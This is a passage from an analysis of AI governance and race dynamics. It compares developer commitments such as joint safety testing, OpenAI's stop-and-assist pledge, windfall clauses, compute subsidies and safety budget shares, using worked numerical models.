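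Developers can also do safety research together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways, including reporting accidents to one another and pooling computing power for safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, has a fund for outside research and an agreement on sharing information.

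Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make this kind of cooperation more likely: developers trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, risk little by cooperating when a rival doesn't, and gain little by not cooperating when others do. Joint testing meets the last two conditions much better than a joint pause. A developer may lose the race if a rival secretly ends a pause, but loses only some staff time if a rival quits a testing programme.

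Fear of antitrust law discourages even joint research. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. Felstead suggests new laws modelled on existing ones for joint research. One existing law, from 1984, covers competitors who notify the government of their research venture. It limits the damages they owe to the losses they actually cause, instead of three times that amount.

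### Stopping to help a rival

The most demanding promise is also in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that shares its values and is close to reaching AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Suppose that, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second team and 0.3 ahead of the third, and enmity is 0.5. With all three racing, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the second team withdraws, the leader can take more precautions without losing to the third, and the chance falls to 40 percent. The promise still helps when another developer refuses to make it, but the benefit depends on how close that developer is to the leader. The second team's help could also speed up capabilities if the leader used the extra staff and chips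 for anything other than safety.

The promise's greatest weakness is that it is hard to check, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful, shares its values and is closer to AGI. OpenAI also says in its charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, so its managers can cite a principle for either stopping or continuing. The closer OpenAI comes to AGI, the more it would give up by admitting that a rival was closer.

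It is doubtful that the promise still binds OpenAI. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the company adopt the charter as a condition of not opposing its restructuring. Not For Private Gain welcomed this, but noted that OpenAI would have to write the promise into its certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding, and had not done so. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that they do not mention stepping aside. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to letting anyone else finish first.

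### Sharing the winnings

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors proposed the windfall clause, a promise by a developer to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The clause leaves developers free to compete but reduces how much they lose if a rival wins. Because any one company is unlikely to make such profits, a developer gives up little by signing.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed, so that nobody pledges alone. But then any developer can block it by not signing. Bova and colleagues' formulas suggest that developers may not need everyone to join. In the earlier example, developer A led B by 0.3 and each pledged half the prize. The table applies the formulas to each developer separately, according to whether it has signed.

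| Who has signed | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 40% |
| Only B, the runner-up | 0.68 | 32% |
| Only A, the leader | 0.86 | 14% |
| Both | 1.00 | 0% |

The leader's pledge has most of the effect, because it makes losing less bad for B and so gives B less reason to take risks to overtake A. A also gains, since its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.77 even if B never signs. A leading developer that believed it was in such a race would therefore have a selfish reason to sign first.

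A windfall clause is easy to check because it is a contract and companies report their profits, but it is really tested only after a company has won. OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. It used to limit investors' returns and reserve everything above the limit for its nonprofit, much like a windfall clause. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's restructuring removed the limits and gave the nonprofit a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition fears that this gives the nonprofit, which can halt a release for safety reasons, a motive to prefer speed.

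### Subsidies for careful developers

Governments could also pay for safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a subsidy for computing power, which developers can use for either safety or performance. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

$$X_s^{\alpha}\,X_p^{-\theta\beta},$$

where $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the computing power it uses for safety and performance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly each kind of work pays off. The last parameter, $\theta$, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

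Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, a developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and a subsidy lets it double both kinds of work. Its chance rises to 91 percent if $\theta$ is 0.5, but falls to 86 percent if $\theta$ is 2, when better models are much harder to make safe. Developers can also change how they divide computing power between the two. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a subsidy improves safety only if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$, which is 1 in this example.

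Jensen and colleagues find that a government subsidy for only the most careful developer often makes a disaster more likely if that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rivals, who may cut corners to keep up. A large enough subsidy to one developer has the opposite effect, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This second result assumes that the winner's prize does not depend on how good its AI is, and the policy would require a government to choose a monopolist. The findings come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, so they are less certain than a proof.

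A developer can undo part of a grant of computing power restricted to safety research by moving its own computing power from safety to capabilities. If it already uses 5 units for safety, receives 10 more, and moves its own 5 to capabilities, safety gains only 5 units and the government has paid for faster capability research. Requiring the developer to maintain its own safety spending would prevent this. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work should study a similar bargain, in which a developer gets cheaper computing power in return for committing to a level of safety.

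### One developer with 100 units of computing power

The principles about amounts and aims can lead to very different budgets. Suppose a developer and its rival each have 100 units of computing power, initially split as in Gan's model, with 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. The developer leads by three months. As in Gan's main scenario, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so halving that power reduces the speed by about 29 percent. For simplicity, neither company's total grows.

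The table applies three principles to the developer alone. Under the first, the developer gives a third of its research computing power to safety, following Bengio and colleagues. Under a strong version of the defence principle, it gives half to safety and defence. In the last row, effort rises with danger, so the developer changes nothing until AI can fully automate coding, and then follows the AI Futures Project's minimums of 70 units for customers and 25 for published safety research.

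| Principle | Capability | Safety and defence | Customers | Speed of capability research | Lead lasts if the rival changes nothing | Lead lasts if the rival moves 20 units from customers to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third for safety | 36.7 | 18.3 | 45 | 86% | 21 months | 9 months |
| Half for safety and defence | 27.5 | 27.5 | 45 | 74% | 12 months | 7 months |
| Effort that rises with danger, after the trigger | 5 | 25 | 70 | 32% | 4 months | 3 months |

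A developer could maintain the one-third share for quite a long time without help from its rival. It could not follow the last principle alone for even half a year, and it would have to follow that principle at the most dangerous stage. The lead would last slightly longer if safety research also advanced capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25 units of safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 units of capability research. On that assumption, the lead would last more than five months, but partly because the developer had slowed down less.

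The rival's best response isn't obvious. In Gan's main scenario, a small cut by one developer does not change its rivals' pace, and a large cut leads them to slow down a little. The customer minimum could also reduce the rival's revenue, because the developer now has 56 percent more computing power for serving customers and could lower its prices. The rival would then lose more business if it moved 20 units out of customer service. But the move might soon give it the better model, for which many customers would pay extra.

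If a law makes both companies follow the same rule, the leader stays the same distance ahead, but the rival takes longer to cover that distance. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, a three-month lead would grow to more than nine months. A careful leader would have more time to study a dangerous model before its rival had one, although a careless leader would get the same extra time.

The developer could also take computing power for the extra safety work from its customers and keep its full speed. To give a third of research to safety, it would need 25 units for safety, leaving only 25 for customers, and the rival could take much of the business it turned away. Gan finds that once capability research uses more than 64 percent of computing power, customers lose less service if the developer takes computing power from that research instead. According to one leading developer's accounts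 for 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that it should cut capability research first.

### Where the principles conflict

The table gives a rough judgement of each principle on the four tests.

| Principle | Weakens the incentive to race | Outsiders can check | Helps if one developer refuses | Could speed up capabilities |
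|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share | No | Mostly, from records | A little | Yes, if safety research spills over |
| Effort that rises with danger | Partly | Only with deep access | Not for long | Only slightly |
| Defence first | A little | Results, but not effort | Yes, for a time | Yes, because attackers can use the same abilities |
| Work the market neglects | No | Hardly | Yes | Only slightly |
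| Publishing safety research | A little | Yes | Yes | Somewhat |
| Stop and assist | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Yes, if the help goes to capabilities |
| Windfall clause | Yes | Yes, but only after the race | Yes, if the leader has signed | Hardly |
| Subsidised computing power | Only if very large | Yes | Depends on who receives it | Yes |

Stop-and-assist and the windfall clause weaken the incentive to race the most, but they depend on a developer keeping its promise when breaking it would be most profitable. Outsiders can check much earlier whether a developer has spent a minimum share of its resources on safety or published its safety research, but these commitments barely change the reward for winning. A developer could reasonably combine the two kinds of principle, for example by signing a windfall clause and publishing its safety research.

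Other combinations of principles conflict. Publishing safety work can remove the commercial advantage that paid for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new safeguard costs $50 million and would bring in $80 million of extra business while only one developer has it. If the developer publishes the method immediately and rivals copy it halfway through that period, the developer earns $40 million and loses $10 million overall, so a company that cared only about profit would not have developed it. The developer could publish later, but its rivals' models would be less safe in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments offer prizes and promise in advance to buy certain results. In this example, any prize above $10 million would make developing the safeguard and publishing it immediately profitable.

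Outside checks conflict with the aim of not speeding up capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. That reason is legitimate, but a developer with something to hide would give it too. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing evidence, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

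Principles about timing also conflict. If effort rises with danger, a developer does most of its safety work late. Gan finds it better to start with a high share of safety research relative to customer service and reduce it over time, because knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later stage. But the AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when speed is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with the research. A developer can do both by funding safety research early and saving its longest delays for its most dangerous models. A single trigger that raised safety spending only at 205 points would come too late for the early research.
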